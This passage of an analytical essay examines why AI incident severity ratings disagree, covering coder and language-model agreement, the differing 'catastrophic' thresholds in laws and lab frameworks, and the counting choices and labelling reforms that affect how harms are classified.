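*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) comes closer to testing a two-way split. Coders used yes-or-no flags to mark the worst cases in a collection of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. A second coding of 150 incidents produced only moderate agreement on those flags, though agreement on the type of harm was acceptable. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severities because they lack information.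 Sorting by subject seems easier, since a language model closely matched human coders in the test by Rao and colleagues.

### Can language models do better?

MIT also gave the ten incidents to eight language models. It compared the models' ratings with the labels the two reviewers settled on after discussing their differences. Several models' severity ratings matched those labels at least as well as the reviewers' ratings had matched each other.

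However, the reviewers had a harder test than the models. The reviewers' score compares two separate first impressions, each with its own mistakes, while the models' scores compare their answers with labels the reviewers had already corrected together. So a model that matches the reviewers' score isn't necessarily as reliable as a reviewer.

The models did poorly on the EU risk levels, and four of the eight did worse than chance. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement. However, the team developed and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans to set aside other incidents to test this.

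Models also differ in consistency. When the team ran each one three times, Opus 4.6 was 94 percent consistent on average and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 was 69 percent. Consistency makes trends easier to follow, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

Some published statistics already depend on such ratings. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model generates the monitor's severity labels, and each event gets the most common label among its news articles. If one article describes actual harm and two describe only a danger, the event counts as a hazard, even if someone was harmed and only the first article reported it.

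Expert opinion and incident records can also produce very different priorities. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares software security experts' ranking of language model risks with one based on recorded incidents. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, ranked first by expert opinion but twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth by expert opinion and second by incidents. Agreement between the rankings, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't rule out agreement no better than chance. Either ranking could be a sensible guide, because incident records favour common harms and experts may be thinking of what an attacker could do next.

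### Where the gravest class begins

Some inconsistency would remain even with better coders, because the definitions differ. The table shows where the most severe class begins in eight sources. One is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that the Delphi researchers used for comparison, and another is the tournament with the threshold of 800 million deaths. The last column gives the financial threshold divided by the number of people.

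| Source | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| New York's original RAISE Act | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus question | 1,000 deaths | $200 billion | $200 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured (taken as 2,000) | Hundreds of billions of dollars (taken as $200 billion) | $100 million |
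| Delphi study | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Anthropic, for new weapons only | As much damage as COVID-19, which killed about 7 million | None | None |
| Forecasting tournament | 800 million deaths | None | None |
| Grey and Segerie | About 10 percent of humanity affected, or over 800 million | None | None |

Each source sets two separate thresholds for its gravest class, and an outcome needs to meet only one of them. The last column therefore doesn't show what anyone thinks a life is worth. California's legislature, for example, didn't say that it would accept 50 deaths to save $1 billion. The thresholds also don't combine, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither of California's.

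The Delphi scale shows how accidental the ratio can be. Its "substantial" and "severe" levels begin at about $1 million per casualty, but "catastrophic" begins at $100,000 per death. If the researchers had kept their original $10 billion threshold, that last figure would have been $10,000, even with the same view of the value of human life.

The ratio shows how easily a purely financial loss can qualify as catastrophic compared with a loss of life. Suppose one cyberattack costs $150 billion and kills nobody, and another kills 3,000 people and does little financial damage. On the Delphi scale, the first is catastrophic and the second is only "severe", but only the second meets OpenAI's threshold. Two people who agree on every fact about both attacks could therefore rank them in opposite orders if they use different scales.

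Among the five sources that set both financial and human thresholds, the financial thresholds differ by up to a factor of 200 and the human thresholds by up to a factor of 20,000. The human thresholds aren't fully comparable, since some include serious injuries, but no plausible adjustment for injuries would close a gap that large. Saying that a risk has a 10 percent chance of being "catastrophic" therefore means very little without stating the threshold.

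### Four choices that change a classification

People applying the same threshold can also reach different answers, depending on what they count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful conversations these entries described rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people, and the others were safety-test reports and composite accounts that could cover very many users.

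People can count a risk's harm per incident, per model or per year. OpenAI's framework covers what a particular model can do, while the Delphi study combined all AI systems over five years. One expert in the study wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by five. An expert who imagined a single fraud would have needed a far larger event to reach the same level. Fraud can therefore be catastrophic in one document and everyday in another, even if both use the same estimate of how much criminals steal.

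Another choice is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI system. One Delphi expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and die waiting. The expert suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that many of these patients can't afford, some of them would have died anyway. It isn't obvious whether someone classifying the risk should count every death or only the difference in deaths between the two methods.

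People may also classify a risk differently depending on whether they subtract benefits from harms. If AI put a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay. An expert pointed out that this would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. Someone who subtracted everyone else's gains might find no net loss.

A third choice is how much of the blame to assign to AI. In the voice-cloning case, the father would have kept his $19,000 if any one of the criminal, the cloning tool or the instant bank transfer had been missing. A test that asks what would have happened without each cause therefore assigns the whole loss to each of them, and adding these up would count $57,000 of harm from a $19,000 theft. Dividing the blame avoids this, but there is no formula for the tool's share.

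The Delphi experts differed on whether to count the harms a risk leads to as part of that risk. One gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. Another gave lack of transparency only a small chance because they counted its consequences under other risks. Estimates of how much AI contributes to a harm can also be extremely wide. One expert put the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war in Ukraine at between 1,000 and 100,000, a range that starts below OpenAI's threshold and ends far above it.

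These choices compound. At the estimated $500 billion a year, worldwide cybercrime costs $2.5 trillion over five years, 25 times the Delphi threshold. If 90 percent of that crime would have happened without AI, the remaining $250 billion is still catastrophic. If only a third of that remainder is then attributed to AI, the figure is about $83 billion, which falls into the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". These percentages are invented, but anyone who classifies cybercrime has to make similar assumptions, and most sources don't state theirs.

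The fourth choice is how to treat **harms that can't be measured in deaths or money**. In the Delphi study, one expert judged disinformation by its effect on democratic norms and thought the danger to elections overwhelmingly high. Another judged it by deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both used the scale properly, because they weren't told which kind of harm to consider. OpenAI's threshold doesn't cover damage to a democracy, which may be why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The Delphi scale also had no suitable column for the possible suffering of AI systems, and the researchers left that risk out of their main charts.

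### Would better labels help?

Separate labels for severity and breadth would prevent some needless arguments. Two people may disagree about whether ten million frauds are a catastrophe but still agree to record a loss of $19,000 per victim and ten million victims. A developer or regulator could then set separate limits for severity and breadth, much as the Dutch flood committee did for individual and societal risk.

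But separate labels wouldn't make judgements of severity much more reliable. MIT's reviewers scored ten types of harm separately, and their kappa was still only 0.31. Breadth can also be hard to measure, because many victims never report what happened.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a related distinction between exposure and harm per exposure. If ten times as many people use a chatbot and five times as many come to harm, total harm has grown but each user's risk has halved. Under their scheme, this trend would count as "mitigating". That label describes the product fairly but is an unfortunate one for a problem with five times as many victims, so a regulator should publish total harm alongside it.

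They also offer a standard way to word the question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. In the fraud case, the question might be "Among adults who receive a call from a cloned voice, how many lose more than $10,000 per year?" This wording settles the unit and the period before anyone starts counting. The baseline and the share of blame would each need a separate sentence.

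Their method also labels a risk "unclassifiable" if experts can't agree on a range or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This avoids false precision, but it would probably exclude the rare catastrophes that the strictest rules are meant to prevent, so developers would still need capability thresholds for those.

The evidence for worked examples is more direct. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers rated the harmfulness of 1,000 language model responses to programming requests on a four-level scale. Before labelling, they discussed the definitions, added explanations and chose examples. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.91 and 0.95, far above those in the other studies.

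The task was much narrower than rating everything from insults to pandemics, and the people who wrote the definitions also applied them. There was no comparison group without examples, so it isn't possible to tell how much the examples helped. Still, they cost little, and a regulator or developer could publish its answers to borderline cases such as these:

- A cyberattack costs $50 billion and kills nobody.
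- An attack kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage.
- One AI agent commits ten million frauds of $19,000 each.
- In one year, 2,000 people die after separate conversations in which chatbots gave bad medical advice.

Each answer should give the unit, baseline and share of blame used to reach it. Real incidents could supply more cases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents that already had labels under CSET's scheme. The publisher should then test the examples by having coders who didn't help write them classify new cases. Otherwise the test may only show that people can remember the answers.

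Like Gasiola and colleagues, Vei and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of scoring them. When Vei and colleagues added noise to the labels in their experiments, the ranking of harm categories stayed stable. A ranking would help a company decide what to fix first. But a law or a release rule still needs a cutoff, and the people who set it will face the same four choices.

Whatever scale they use, publishers could show how far their raters disagreed. If nine experts put a risk at 3 percent and a tenth put it at 93, the published average of 12 percent would hide the disagreement. A regulator who saw the individual estimates could ask the tenth expert to explain.
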